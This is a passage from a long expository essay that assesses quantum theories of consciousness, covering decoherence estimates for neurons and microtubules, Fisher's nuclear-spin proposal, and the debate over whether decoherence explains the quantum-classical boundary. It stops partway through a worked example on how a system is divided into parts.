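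Supporters still rely on the 2002 calculation. In *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* (2025), Sergi, Messina and colleagues say they know of no other study that explicitly calculates both decoherence and gravitational collapse times in microtubules. They consider 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ seconds long enough for the theory, although a superposition would have to last at least 250 times longer to collapse after a fortieth of a second. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown entanglement between microtubules in different neurons.

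### Whether conscious processes could run in picoseconds

Georgiev accepts that quantum states in the brain change quickly and argues that conscious processes do too. Georgiev starts with Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information at temperature T. At 310 K this is

k_BT ln 2 = 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The Planck–Einstein relation, E = ħω, converts an energy into the rate at which a quantum state's phase rotates. Dividing by ħ gives 2.8 × 10¹³ radians per second, so one full rotation takes

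2π/ω = 0.22 picoseconds.

Using k_BT without the factor ln 2 gives about 0.15 picoseconds. Georgiev concludes that signals strong enough to stand out from thermal noise must involve processes at least this fast. He therefore treats a millisecond spike as a short-term memory of billions of nearly identical conscious events and argues that quantum theories of consciousness operating over milliseconds conflict with the Schrödinger equation.

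This last claim is too strong. The rate at which a superposition changes depends on the energy difference between its parts, which can be much smaller than the thermal energy. In the Earth's magnetic field, for example, the spin of a phosphorus nucleus takes about a millisecond to turn once. Georgiev accepts that interference between states with similar energies can slow a quantum process, but thinks evolution would have selected against this because slower processes compute less. This is an argument about what would be useful to an organism, and the Schrödinger equation permits both fast and slow processes.

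A fast process is also vulnerable to decoherence unless it finishes, or at least gets well under way, before the environment records which alternative has occurred. After one 0.22-picosecond rotation, a superposition with Tegmark's microtubule decoherence time of 10⁻¹³ seconds would retain about a tenth of its interference. A single ion displaced across a membrane would retain less than a billionth, and a whole neuron effectively none.

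Making the process faster does not necessarily help, because the relation between energy and rate also governs interactions with the surroundings. Suppose a molecule's energy of interaction with nearby water differs by k_BT ln 2 between the two states in a superposition. Their relative phase then shifts by one radian in 0.036 picoseconds. The shift varies across the many possible arrangements of the water molecules, so the interference averages out. Interactions as strong as the thermal energy can therefore destroy a superposition well before the molecule completes one of Georgiev's rotations.

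*Quantum Mechanical Aspects of Cell Microtubules* (2010) makes the more modest claim that even 10⁻¹³ seconds of coherence could help microtubules transfer energy and signals efficiently. This is plausible, since energy can move between neighbouring molecules in that time. But the superposition would not last until a neuron fired, though the molecules would pass on the result of the brief quantum process.

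Georgiev's second answer is that decoherence of the parts is helpful. He proves that the entanglement between systems cannot change unless they interact. Two parts of a brain can therefore become entangled only by interacting, which decoheres each of them. Isolating the parts would leave them in separate states, which in his theory means separate minds. He also objects to proposals that put many molecules into the same state, because this makes the whole simpler. Describing three three-level systems takes 27 amplitudes if they are entangled in a general way, nine if they are separate, and three if they are all in the same state.

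On this view, Tegmark's short decoherence times measure how quickly the parts of a mind become entangled. But the interactions in his calculation are the same whether or not the ions and water belong to the mind. Fast decoherence would stop being an objection only if the entanglement stopped at some boundary.

### Nuclear spins in phosphate clusters

The physicist Matthew Fisher looked for a quantum property that electrical forces would not disturb. The nucleus of ordinary phosphorus has a spin of one half, which responds to magnetic fields but not directly to electric ones. Collisions that reveal a phosphate ion's position within 10⁻¹⁴ seconds may therefore leave the spin of its phosphorus nucleus almost unchanged. According to *The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop*, Fisher estimated that this spin stays coherent for about one second in solution and about 100,000 seconds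 (28 hours) inside a cluster called a Posner molecule.

A Posner molecule, Ca₉(PO₄)₆, has eight calcium ions at the corners of a distorted cube, a ninth at the centre and a phosphate ion near the middle of each face. Only 0.135 per cent of natural calcium has nuclear spin, so the six phosphorus nuclei have few other magnetic nuclei nearby. Swift, Fisher and Van de Walle (2017), in *Posner molecules*, calculated the molecule's structure from basic quantum mechanics and concluded that it provides an ideal environment for very long coherence times.

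In Fisher's proposal, the two phosphorus nuclei of an entangled pair end up in different Posner molecules. Their entanglement affects which molecules bind, and bound molecules break up and release calcium, which influences whether neurons fire. *Entanglement and coherence in pure and doped Posner molecules* (2023) models two molecules that each start with one nucleus of an entangled pair. The spins would need to stay coherent only until binding, because the release of calcium would leave a record in the tissue. The proposal therefore avoids the objection that a quantum process in constant contact with neurons must decohere.

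Later calculations gave shorter times. *Posner qubits* (2018) included the magnetic interactions between the nuclei and derived an upper limit of 37 minutes for entanglement between two Posner molecules, but argued that the real figure is probably much lower. *The Biological Qubit* (2022) simulated the asymmetric shapes the molecule takes in practice, whereas earlier studies had assumed a symmetric one. Entanglement between two of the molecules disappeared in less than a second, while entanglement between calcium phosphate dimers, which are smaller clusters with fewer phosphorus nuclei, lasted for hundreds of seconds.

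These times are long enough for neural processes, but they all come from calculations. Researchers would have to find the clusters in working neurons and show that their spins are entangled and that the entanglement changes calcium release. Lithium might replace some of the calcium, which would allow a partial test because lithium-6 and lithium-7 have different nuclear spins. However, lithium-7 is also about 17 per cent heavier. An isotope effect could come from this difference in mass, or from a brief effect of spin on a chemical reaction, without lasting entanglement.

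### Ion channels

Potassium ions cross a neuron's membrane in single file through a narrow filter in a channel protein. Vaziri and Plenio suggested in 2010 that an ion might be in a superposition of several positions in the filter. They proposed applying an oscillating electric field to the channel and looking for peaks in the current at particular frequencies, which would be a sign of coherence.

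Tegmark's formula gives a rough estimate of how long such a superposition could last. For two positions 0.3 nanometres apart and an outside ion 2 nanometres away, the decoherence time is between one and two picoseconds. The real time is probably shorter, because the water in the filter and the oxygen atoms in its walls are much closer than that ion. A fast channel passes about 100 million ions per second, or one every 10 nanoseconds, which is thousands of times longer than the estimated decoherence time.

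Quantum mechanics may still matter to how an ion channel works. Chemists need it to calculate how strongly an ion binds to the surrounding oxygen atoms, and therefore which ions get through. This binding is a quantum effect in chemistry, like the bonds that hold the protein together, and it does not require an ion to remain in two places at once for as long as a neuron takes to fire.

### Light and energy transfer in microtubules

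Each tubulin dimer contains eight tryptophans, amino acids that absorb ultraviolet light and can pass the energy to one another. A packet of energy shared by a group of tryptophans is in a superposition of being on each of them. *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks* (2026) models this sharing over picoseconds. It compares sections of a microtubule such as spirals of 13 dimers (104 tryptophans) and filaments of 100 dimers (800 tryptophans).

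In a perfectly regular microtubule, the state that emits light most strongly spreads across the whole structure. Variations in the protein's shape or in the energies of the tryptophans break this state into localised pieces. Real proteins constantly change shape at body temperature, so the fragmented case is more realistic.

Kalra and colleagues measured energy transfer in purified microtubules in 2023. They excited the tryptophans with ultraviolet light and added molecules that absorb the energy, then used changes in how long the protein glowed to calculate how far the energy had travelled. It moved about 6.6 nanometres, less than the length of one tubulin dimer. The anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane reduced the distance. Standard theory predicted less movement than they observed, so some additional effect may be involved. But energy can also move by random hops, so the distance does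 not show that the excitation stayed in a superposition.

Babcock and colleagues reported in 2024 that tubulin emits a larger share of the ultraviolet light it absorbs when assembled into microtubules. They attribute this to superradiance, in which many molecules share an excitation and emit light together. This would be a quantum effect, but it would involve brief electronic excitations rather than a protein held in a superposition of two shapes for milliseconds.

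Sergi and colleagues also cite experiments on electromagnetic resonances in microtubules as evidence for coherence lasting 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. But bells and electrical circuits also oscillate at preferred frequencies, so a resonance alone doesn't establish quantum coherence. To show a superposition of two tubulin shapes, experimenters would need to make the two states interfere and detect a result that depends on the phase between them.

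Kerskens and Pérez looked for quantum effects in whole brains. In 2022 they reported that magnetic resonance imaging had detected unusual signals that followed the heartbeat in conscious volunteers. They argued that the signals came from entangled nuclear spins, and that whatever had entangled them must itself be quantum. Their approach resembles the test that Neven and colleagues propose for biological material. But ordinary magnetic interactions between the hydrogen nuclei in water can produce signals of the same general type, known as zero quantum coherence, which does not imply entanglement despite its name. The experiment would have to rule out this source before anyone could draw conclusions about the brain.

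### Anaesthetics and drugs that bind to microtubules

If anaesthetics remove consciousness by acting on microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules might make them less effective. Khan, Wiest and colleagues tested this in 2024. They injected rats with epothilone B, a drug that binds to microtubules and reaches the brain, and then exposed them to 4 per cent isoflurane. As in the xenon study on mice, they counted an animal as unconscious when it could no longer turn over. Rats given epothilone B took 69 seconds longer on average to reach that point, a large effect of 1.9 standard deviations.

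The result supports the idea that microtubules contribute to isoflurane's action, but it does not show that they do so through quantum states. Microtubules carry material along axons and help maintain synapses, so stabilising them could change how neurons communicate even if the brain is purely classical. Isoflurane also acts on other proteins, including syntaxin, which helps release neurotransmitters. Repeating the experiment with several anaesthetics and stabilising drugs would show how general the effect is, but it would still measure only behaviour.

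Kalra and colleagues found that anaesthetics shorten energy transfer, but an anaesthetic molecule that binds near a tryptophan can alter the path of the energy without playing any part in consciousness. To link energy transfer to anaesthesia, researchers would have to change it in living neurons without disturbing the other functions of microtubules, and see whether the dose needed for anaesthesia changed. The xenon experiments avoid some of these problems, but they would not show a lasting superposition either.

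### Which superpositions remain possible

The candidates differ mainly in how strongly the environment responds to the difference between the alternatives:

| Superposition | Estimated lifetime | Relevant process | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron firing and resting | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁷ s | Spike, 10⁻³ s | Ruled out |
| One ion on both sides of a membrane | 10⁻¹⁴ s | Spike, 10⁻³ s | Ruled out |
| Microtubule kink in two places | 10⁻¹³ s | Travel along a short tube, 5 × 10⁻⁷ s | Ruled out |
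| Tubulin in two shapes | Nanoseconds with realistic distances; up to 0.1 s in the most favourable estimate | Gravitational collapse, 0.025 to 0.5 s | Unlikely, but not tested directly |
| Excitation shared by tryptophans | Picoseconds in models | Energy transfer within a protein | Plausible, with no known role in thought |
| Entangled phosphorus nuclei | Under a second to hundreds of seconds, depending on the cluster | Calcium release, about 10⁻³ s | Not tested in neurons |

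"Ruled out" here means that the superposition cannot last long enough to influence the process beside it. Such states could still form briefly, so Pearce can still identify experience with states that last less than a femtosecond. But the calculations exclude any theory that needs a spike, or the distribution of ions behind it, to stay in superposition while a person perceives or decides something. Hagan and colleagues concede this for neurons, and the margin is so large that correcting Tegmark's approximations makes no practical difference.

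No calculation comparable to Tegmark's rules out nuclear spins, because the electrical forces that dominate his estimates barely affect them. The main difficulty with Fisher's theory is that spins so isolated from their surroundings have few ways to influence a neuron. The theory therefore depends on a chemical step that is sensitive to entanglement and strong enough to change calcium release.

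## Whether a constantly measured brain has a quantum state of its own

The environmental measurements that produce Georgiev's observable brain also entangle it with its surroundings, so the brain has no state vector of its own. In the 2025 paper, Georgiev defines the state vector for an isolated system, but a monitored brain is not isolated. This is a problem for every account that identifies experience with a quantum state of the brain. Fast decoherence makes the problem worse because the brain loses its state vector sooner.

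### Two monitored qubits

Physicists check whether a system has a state vector by calculating its purity, Tr ρ², which is the sum of the squared magnitudes of the entries in its density matrix. *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026) explains that purity is 1 for a pure state and less than 1 for a mixed one. According to *An introduction to Markovian open quantum systems* (2025), any entanglement between two parts of a pure system makes the reduced state of each part mixed.

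Take two qubits in a brain, such as two charges that can each occupy position 0 or position 1 in a protein. They start in the entangled state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. The environment then responds to their positions, which gives

(|00⟩|e₀⟩ + |11⟩|e₁⟩)/√2.

Let s be the overlap between e₀ and e₁, a number from 0 to 1. The pair's density matrix has four nonzero entries, two of 1/2 on the diagonal and two of s/2 off it. Its purity is therefore

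¼ + ¼ + s²/4 + s²/4 = (1 + s²)/2.

Concurrence measures the entanglement between two qubits on a scale from 0 to 1. For a density matrix of this form, it is twice the size of an off-diagonal entry, so the concurrence within the pair is s. On the same scale, the pair's entanglement with the environment is √(1 − s²). The squares of the two add up to 1, so the entanglement within the pair decreases as the pair becomes more entangled with the environment.

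Suppose the environment consists of particles that each distinguish 00 from 11 only slightly, with an overlap of 0.99:

| Particles that have interacted | Purity of the pair | Entanglement within the pair | Entanglement with the particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| 300 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.00004 | 1.00 |

If even a single particle becomes entangled with the pair, the pair no longer has a state vector of its own, although hardly any measurement on the pair would reveal the change. If a theory requires an exact state vector for a mind to exist, it implies that the mind ceases to exist at that point. A theory could instead tolerate a little entanglement, but it would need to specify how much, and neither Georgiev nor D'Ariano and Faggin give a figure.

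When s reaches 0, the pair is in an equal mixture of 00 and 11 with no entanglement left. The two positions still match, but the correlation is classical. Collapse would restore the purity that decoherence removed, giving the pair a state vector again, either |00⟩ or |11⟩. But in both cases each qubit has a state vector of its own, so collapse would not restore the entanglement that was supposed to unify the mind.

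Some entangled states can survive monitoring. If the environment responds only to how many of the qubits are in position 1, it responds the same way to |01⟩ and |10⟩, so (|01⟩ + |10⟩)/√2 stays pure and entangled. The surroundings of two charges very close together might respond in nearly this way. Charges in different neurons have different ions and water molecules beside them, so the environment easily records which of the two has moved.

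### One mind for each factor of the universe

Georgiev's rule for counting minds starts with the state vector of the universe. In the 2020 paper on the mind–brain problem, Georgiev writes it as a product,

|Ψ_U⟩ = |Ψ₁⟩|Ψ₂⟩…|Ψₖ⟩,

and continues until no factor can be split further. Each remaining factor is one mind. A particle that is not entangled with anything has an elementary mind of its own, while entangled particles share one.

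The requirement that a factor cannot be split prevents minds from containing other minds. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a state vector. Their product is also a state vector, so if every state vector were a mind, there would be a third mind containing both of theirs. Georgiev compares this to a conversation between two friends, in which neither has direct access to the other's experiences and the two together are not a further person who has both.

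Georgiev presents the same reasoning in 2021 as a theorem that quantum purity cannot bind experiences together. If it did, he argues, Alice and Bob would form that third mind, which he considers paradoxical. The argument shows that purity is not sufficient for a single mind, but his rule still makes it necessary. In the 2023 paper, he attributes minds only to pure states that do not factor. To have a mind, a brain must therefore not be entangled with anything outside it, and its parts must be entangled with one another. The monitored pair fails the first condition before collapse and the second afterwards.

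Georgiev also uses free will to support the rule. If Alice and Bob each choose independently between two equally likely outcomes, their choices have two bits of entropy in total. If they are entangled so that their outcomes are always opposite, the total is one bit, which he treats as a single choice by a single mind. But if the heads and tails halves of a coin are sealed at random in two envelopes, the contents also have one bit of entropy in total. The total is lower because the outcomes are correlated, and correlation is not enough to show that one agent chose them.

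The rule gives far too few minds if applied strictly. Entanglement spreads from the ions in a neuron to nearby water, then to blood and bone, and then to the air in the room and the surgeon. Interactions can in principle undo entanglement, but this is extremely unlikely once it has spread through trillions of particles. If the Schrödinger equation always holds, the factor that contains a person's brain grows to include almost everything the brain has ever affected. Georgiev recognises this danger and calls the result a "single universal cosmic mind".

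### Collapse above an energy threshold

To avoid a cosmic mind, Georgiev requires objective reduction, a physical collapse that happens without an observer. The collapse occurs when an entangled system reaches a certain energy, and it separates the system from its surroundings. Georgiev therefore assigns a state vector to the brain, even though he acknowledges that the brain is an open system that constantly receives sensory signals and sends out motor signals. He writes the state of the brain and the world after each collapse as the product |Φ⟩|W⟩.

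He leaves the threshold to be measured, but expects it to be far above the energy of a single particle and slightly below the total energy that an active human brain consumes. That total depends on the period considered. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses 20 joules in a second but only about 4 × 10⁻¹² joules in the 0.22 picoseconds that Georgiev calculates for one rotation of a quantum state. These figures differ by a factor of several trillion, so no one can test the proposal until the period is specified.

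It would also be a remarkable coincidence if a constant of nature fell just below the consumption of one species' brain. Georgiev has a reason to want it there, because with a much lower threshold, collapse would break up the mind before it included much of the cortex, and with a much higher one, the mind would spread well beyond the head. But the fact that the theory requires this value doesn't make the value more likely to be correct.

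Even with the right threshold, the boundary of the entangled system might not match the boundary of the brain. An energy threshold limits how large the system can become but does not determine which particles belong to it. Entanglement spreads to whatever interacts most strongly, so a group that reaches the threshold could contain half the visual cortex along with the fluid and blood vessels around it. In the equations, Georgiev assumes that collapse separates the brain from the world and leaves the brain in one piece, but does not derive this from the threshold.

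Georgiev's proposal also has a difficulty with timing. He identifies the mind with the brain's state vector "at all times" and describes people's access to their own experience as continuous. In his equations, however, the brain and the world are in a product state only at the moments of collapse. They become entangled again within about 10⁻¹³ seconds for the microtubule kink in Tegmark's calculation, and much sooner for a firing neuron. Between collapses, Georgiev's rule therefore includes some of the surroundings in the mind. More frequent collapses would shorten these intervals but would also leave distant parts of the brain less time to become entangled with one another.

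This reliance on collapse fits poorly with Georgiev's 2021 principle that a theory of consciousness is quantum only if its basic claims come from the Schrödinger equation and not from supposed violations of it. He could reply that experience follows the Schrödinger equation and that collapse only selects an outcome. But in his theory, collapse also determines where one mind ends and another begins, and that is a basic claim for a theory of minds.

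### Entanglement inside the brain and outside it

Georgiev's argument that decoherence could help to unify the mind rests on a model of two spins in a magnetic field. Each spin has its own energy in the field, and an interaction of adjustable strength connects them. In the simplest case, the field affects both spins equally and they start in opposite directions, |01⟩. After a time t their state is

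cos(Jt)|01⟩ − i sin(Jt)|10⟩,

where J is the strength of the interaction, expressed as a rate. The entanglement between them is |sin 2Jt|, and the purity of each spin is 1 − ½ sin²(2Jt). At t = π/4J the spins are fully entangled and each has a purity of one half, the minimum. At twice that time they are in |10⟩, unentangled and pure again. If they start in |00⟩ or |11⟩ they never become entangled, so interaction is necessary for entanglement but does not guarantee it.

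In this model each spin decoheres exactly as much as the pair becomes entangled. Georgiev infers that fast decoherence "could assist cognitive binding" across large networks of neurons. This inference holds for a closed pair, where each spin can become entangled only with the other, but a neuron could become entangled with many other systems.

The model can also include an environment that records which spin is in state 1, with an overlap of s between its two records. The entanglement within the pair at time t then falls to s|sin 2Jt|, but the purity of each spin is still 1 − ½ sin²(2Jt). The reduced state of a single spin is the same whether it is entangled only with the other spin or with the environment as well. A short decoherence time for one neuron is therefore no evidence that the neuron is becoming bound to other neurons, since that depends on what it interacts with.

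In Tegmark's calculations, the partners are the water molecules and ions next to the membrane. Georgiev identifies the conscious self with the quantum state of entangled proteins in the membranes of millions of cortical neurons, including ion channels and the proteins that release transmitters. These proteins are in constant contact with the same water and ions. Georgiev counts glial cells among the things that measure the brain, but they surround neurons and exchange ions with them through the same fluid that carries signals between neurons. The theory requires interactions among neurons to unify the mind and interactions with glia to produce its public record, but the Schrödinger equation applies to both the same way.

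Georgiev could include the water, ions and glia in the mind. Many external entanglement partners would then be internal, and Tegmark's short decoherence times would be less of a problem for Georgiev's view. But the fluid around neurons exchanges molecules with the blood, which reaches the whole body, so any boundary would again depend on collapse.

Whether two molecules can become entangled before they decohere also depends on the distance between them. If two neighbouring molecules interact with the strength of Georgiev's minimum signal energy, k_BT ln 2, they could become fully entangled in 0.03 picoseconds. This is shorter than the decoherence time of 0.1 picoseconds that Tegmark calculates for the microtubule kink, so brief entanglement between neighbours is plausible. But distant molecules face the same obstacle as Pearce's distant neurons. Light takes 100 picoseconds to travel three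 centimetres, a thousand times that decoherence time, so molecules that far apart would each have time to become entangled with their own surroundings before even light could connect them.

Georgiev's theorem that entanglement cannot change without interaction also complicates his claim that split-brain surgery creates two minds. Cutting the connection between the hemispheres only removes an interaction, so by his theorem it would preserve any entanglement they already had. The same applies to anaesthetics that isolate quantum excitations from the rest of the brain. In both cases something else must first end the entanglement, and the lack of interaction could then prevent it from forming again. Georgiev can say that collapse ends the entanglement, but an account without collapse cannot use this explanation.

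### Minds without an energy threshold

D'Ariano and Faggin treat single outcomes as a basic part of nature, so they do not need an energy threshold. They illustrate this with a circuit in which two minds interact, merge into one, and become two again when measurements turn some of their quantum information into classical information. They define an individual by the continuity of its experience. In their example, a person whose complete quantum state is teleported to matter elsewhere would arrive with the same thoughts and memories.

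An outcome in the environment can make the monitored pair pure again, but the pair's final state depends on the basis in which the environment is measured. Suppose s = 0. If the outcome is e₀, the pair is left in |00⟩, which counts as two minds. If the outcome is (e₀ + e₁)/√2 or (e₀ − e₁)/√2, the pair is left in (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 or (|00⟩ − |11⟩)/√2 respectively, each of which counts as one mind.

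Interactions in tissue favour the first kind of outcome because they produce readable records of where charges are. The second kind requires outcomes that reveal nothing about whether the pair was in 00 or 11. If many particles had interacted with the pair, none of them could reveal this, since one particle that clearly revealed the positions would leave the pair unentangled. D'Ariano and Faggin do not specify the physical system that carries a mind. They leave it to neuroscience and experiments on cognition to identify that system, so they do not explain which interactions in a brain would have the outcomes they need.

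Pearce cannot appeal to single outcomes, because he holds that the Schrödinger equation never fails. In a letter published on HedWeb, a correspondent asks him whether a moment of experience is a pure state of something located in the brain or a larger entangled state that only approximately separates into brain and surroundings; both answers cause problems.

If the superposition that is supposed to unify an experience is a pure state of the brain, the brain must not be entangled with anything outside it at the start of each moment. Pearce compares these moments to the frames of a film, but decoherence during one frame leaves the brain entangled with its surroundings when the next begins. Without collapse, nothing reliably reverses this. Pearce could consider only one branch, as Zeh does, and assign the brain the state that goes with a particular record in the environment. But for the record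 e₀, the monitored pair is in |00⟩, which no longer contains that superposition.

If a moment of experience is instead a larger entangled state, it includes part of the surroundings and keeps growing. Pearce could say that the moment ends when the remaining interference within the brain becomes too weak, but he would need a principled cutoff. Otherwise his account leads to a cosmic mind, which Georgiev introduces collapse to avoid.

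### Whether a mind could be a reduced state

A supporter of quantum-state accounts could identify the mind with the brain's reduced state instead of a state vector. Every brain always has a reduced state, however entangled it is, so the account would require neither collapse nor isolation.

Researchers disagree about whether a reduced state is real enough to be an experience. *The metaphysics of decoherence* (2021) holds that a reduced density matrix does not describe the physical state of a subsystem, because that information is in the state vector of the whole system. *Understanding quantum mechanics* (2020) agrees that the reduced density matrix is not a quantum state relative to the wider system.

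On the other side, *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) describes the density matrix as the most general way to characterise a quantum state, and says it can represent a system that has no pure state. *Density Matrix Realism* (2024) gives reasons to treat some subsystems' density matrices as objective, though less fundamental than the density matrix of the universe. If that is right, a subsystem's reduced state could be an experience.

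*Density Matrix Realism* also points out that physicists assign a pure state to a hydrogen atom, although the atom is entangled with the rest of the universe and its reduced state is heavily mixed. This doesn't show that outside entanglement is harmless, because only the state of the electron relative to the nucleus stays nearly pure. At body temperature, the energy needed to excite that state is almost 400 times the thermal energy, so ordinary collisions don't disturb it. It would be just as hard for signals from the senses to change a mind protected in this way.

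Georgiev rejects reduced states for two reasons. The first is that a density matrix is an observable, he says, so using one would blur the distinction between the unobservable mind and the observable brain. This objection is weak because no measurement on a single system can reveal an unknown density matrix, even though the matrix has the mathematical form of an observable. The second, stronger reason is that every collection of particles has a reduced state, including half of one person's brain together with half of another's, so having one cannot mark the boundary of a mind.

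The reply also undermines the argument from privacy. Suppose the possible states of the monitored pair have the form α|00⟩ + β|11⟩. Once s reaches 0, the pair's reduced state has |α|² and |β|² on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, whatever α and β are. All such density matrices commute, so by the theorem of Barnum and colleagues a single device can broadcast them, in this case by copying 00 as 00 and 11 as 11. A second pair of qubits then has the same reduced state as the first. If the experience is that reduced state, the device has reproduced the experience somewhere else, which Georgiev's theory was meant to rule out.

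Measuring the pair once would still not reveal |α|², but one toss doesn't reveal the bias of a classical coin either, so this kind of hidden information gives no reason to think that experience is quantum. The phase between |00⟩ and |11⟩, which made the original state different from a biased coin, no longer appears in the pair's reduced state. If s is slightly above 0, the possible density matrices do not quite commute, so perfect broadcasting is impossible, but this protection against broadcasting becomes negligible as s shrinks.

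The reduced state also does not explain why a person has one definite experience. If 00 corresponds to seeing red and 11 to seeing yellow, the mixture gives equal weight to both and selects neither. The reduced state of one member of a fully entangled pair contains even less information. *Quantum realism is consistent with quantum facts* (2018) observes that this state has the same form in every basis, and concludes that the part has no state of its own while the pair forms a more unified whole. If an experience were such a reduced state, every qubit fully entangled with something would have the same experience, regardless of what happened to its partner.

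A supporter could avoid this last problem by using the reduced state of the whole brain, which includes the correlations between its neurons. After decoherence, the correlations in the monitored properties are classical ones, such as which cells fire together. Tegmark already identifies the mind with such patterns, without assuming that experience is a quantum state.

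## Whether decoherence alone draws the quantum-classical boundary

The claim that decoherence makes the brain classical may mean more than that decoherence hides interference. It could also mean that each event in the brain has a single outcome, that physics itself separates the brain from its surroundings, or that the brain is deterministic. None of these follows from the loss of interference, so each needs its own argument.

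### Whether a decohered neuron has done one thing

Take a neuron that started in |+⟩, the equal superposition of firing and resting, after its environment has recorded which it is doing. The joint state is

(|F⟩|E_F⟩ + |R⟩|E_R⟩)/√2.

Svozil calculates how well this hides the superposition. If we replace the neuron's reduced state with a plain mixture of firing and resting, the probability of any result from a measurement on the neuron alone changes by at most |αβr|, where α and β are the two amplitudes and r is the overlap between E_F and E_R. With equal amplitudes and an overlap of 0.00004, as in the earlier example with 1,000 weakly interacting particles, the change is at most 1 in 50,000. The limit becomes weaker as the number of alternatives grows. With m alternatives, it can be as high as (m − 1)/2 times the largest overlap. At the same overlap, that reaches 1 for 50,001 firing patterns,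 so it no longer restricts the change at all. A brain has far more patterns than that, although most pairs differ in many neurons and would have much smaller overlaps.

However small the overlap, the joint state still contains both alternatives. If an experimenter could reverse the interaction, acting on the neuron and every particle that had responded to it, measuring X on the neuron would then give +1 every time, whereas it would give +1 only half the time if the neuron had done only one thing. *What Kind of World Supports Darwinian Evolution?* (2026) explains that recovering the interference requires such a joint operation, and that decoherence selects a basis but not an outcome. Svozil also concludes that small overlaps neither pick out a unique result nor turn an improper mixture into a proper one.

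Supporters of Everett's theory accept this but deny that anything is missing. They argue that experience is the only reason to demand a single outcome, and that the surgeon in each branch experiences only one.

Zurek also explains why outcomes seem irrevocable. Classical physics allows someone to reverse a measurement and still keep a record of its result, but quantum physics does not. If even one molecule that reliably recorded the spike escapes the reversal, the neuron remains entangled with it, and measuring X gives random results. A surgeon who remembers the result therefore could not see the superposition restored.

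Decoherence still leaves the probabilities unexplained. Tkachenko (2026) points out in *Timeless Histories* that a reduced state gets its physical meaning from the Born rule, which textbooks introduce as a rule about measurements. Decoherence therefore presupposes the measurement postulates it is supposed to replace, and users of the textbook theory must still choose where to put the quantum-classical boundary. Even calling an overlap of 0.00004 negligible assumes that small amplitudes mean small probabilities.

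Zurek tries to derive the Born rule from a symmetry of entangled states, which he calls envariance. If the two amplitudes in the joint state above are equal, swapping firing and resting in the neuron changes the state, but a matching swap in the environment restores it. Nothing done to the environment alone can alter the neuron's probabilities, so the first swap cannot have altered them, and the two alternatives must be equally likely. If |α|² is 2/3 for firing, Zurek divides firing into two alternatives that the environment can tell apart. The neuron then fires in two of three alternatives with equal amplitudes, so its probability of firing is 2/3.

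The derivation shows what probabilities the branches should have if they have any, but not what a probability of 2/3 means when both outcomes are certain to occur. Some Everettians answer that it is the weight a rational person should give to a branch when making decisions. Tkachenko notes that physicists still dispute the assumptions behind both arguments, and prefers to postulate probabilities for sequences of events. Collapse then only means updating those probabilities when a new record appears. This avoids the circularity but requires a new postulate.

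*A Pragmatist Understanding of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) denies that there is a measurement problem. It holds that an outcome occurs relative to a particular decoherence environment, and that the same interaction may have no outcome relative to another. This view works well in an operating theatre, where everyone shares the same surroundings. It is harder to accept for a person in a perfectly isolated room. This person saw a spike relative to the air in the room, but there was no outcome relative to the world outside. Whether someone had an experience does not seem to depend on which environment another person uses to describe it.

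### Whether the argument assumes a classical environment

All these calculations start by dividing the world into the neuron and its environment. Zurek lists the existence of subsystems among the basic postulates of quantum theory. Without subsystems there would be no measurement problem, because an indivisible universe would follow the Schrödinger equation. In *Decoherence and the Transition from Quantum to Classical—Revisited*, Zurek also says that defining a "system" is a problem that needs new ideas.

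Kastner (2014), in *'Einselection' of Pointer Observables*, argues that using decoherence to explain classical appearances in Everett's theory is circular. In Zurek's spin model, interference disappears because many environmental spins each multiply it by a factor smaller than 1. The calculation assumes that these spins start out separate from the system and from one another, with random states and couplings. In Everett's theory, one state vector describes the whole universe, and Kastner holds that everything in it is always entangled, so the theory doesn't justify assuming independent, randomly prepared spins. She compares the argument to Ludwig Boltzmann's H-theorem, which seemed to derive the growth of entropy from reversible mechanics but assumed that molecules are uncorrelated before they collide.

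Schlosshauer defended einselection by arguing that the laws of physics, not observers, determine the preferred basis, because interactions depend on only a few quantities, such as position. Kastner replies that this does not explain why the environment is independent of the system.

Part of Kastner's charge is too strong, because the phases drop out of the formula she uses and so need not be random. The interference depends on how likely each spin is to be up or down. But correlations among the spins can also matter. If the spins start in an equal superposition of all up and all down, the remaining interference is cos 2Gt, where G is the sum of their couplings, and it keeps returning to full strength. This is a very special state, however. *Interpretation Neutrality in the Classical Domain of Quantum Theory* (2015) suggests a reply to Kastner, that decoherence also occurs from a much wider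 class of initial states, including some in which system and environment are already entangled.

Everett's theory also does not imply that everything is always entangled. A product of separate state vectors is itself a state vector, so the universe could have started with little entanglement, much as cosmologists assume it started with low entropy. Kastner rules out this appeal to initial conditions because the initial condition is a single universal wave function, but that wave function can be a product. The appeal still faces a difficulty, because "little entanglement" has no meaning until someone has divided the universe into parts.

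### Whether physics supplies the division

Physicists can divide the same system into parts in different ways. Two neurons in the state (|F⟩|F⟩ + |R⟩|R⟩)/√2 are fully entangled. But the pair can also be divided so that the product Z₁Z₂, which shows whether the neurons match, belongs to one part and X₁X₂ belongs to the other. Both products have the definite value +1 in this state, so these new parts are not entangled. Whether a system has decohered therefore depends on which part is chosen as the system.

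Tegmark (2014), in *Consciousness as a State of Matter*, calls this the quantum factorization problem. He starts with only the universe's density matrix and its Hamiltonian, the operator for total energy, which governs all change. Neither comes with labels for particles or positions. A natural guess is that objects are the parts that interact least, so Tegmark writes the Hamiltonian as

H = H₁ + H₂ + H₃,

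where H₁ and H₂ belong to the two parts and H₃ is their interaction. He then looks for the division that makes H₃ as small as possible, and proves that it is the one built from states in which the whole system has a definite energy.

Four levels with energies 0, 1, 2 and 4 are enough to show the result. Put them in a two-by-two table, with one part determining the row and the other the column. The strength of the interaction is the size of

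(E₀₀ − E₀₁ − E₁₀ + E₁₁)/4.

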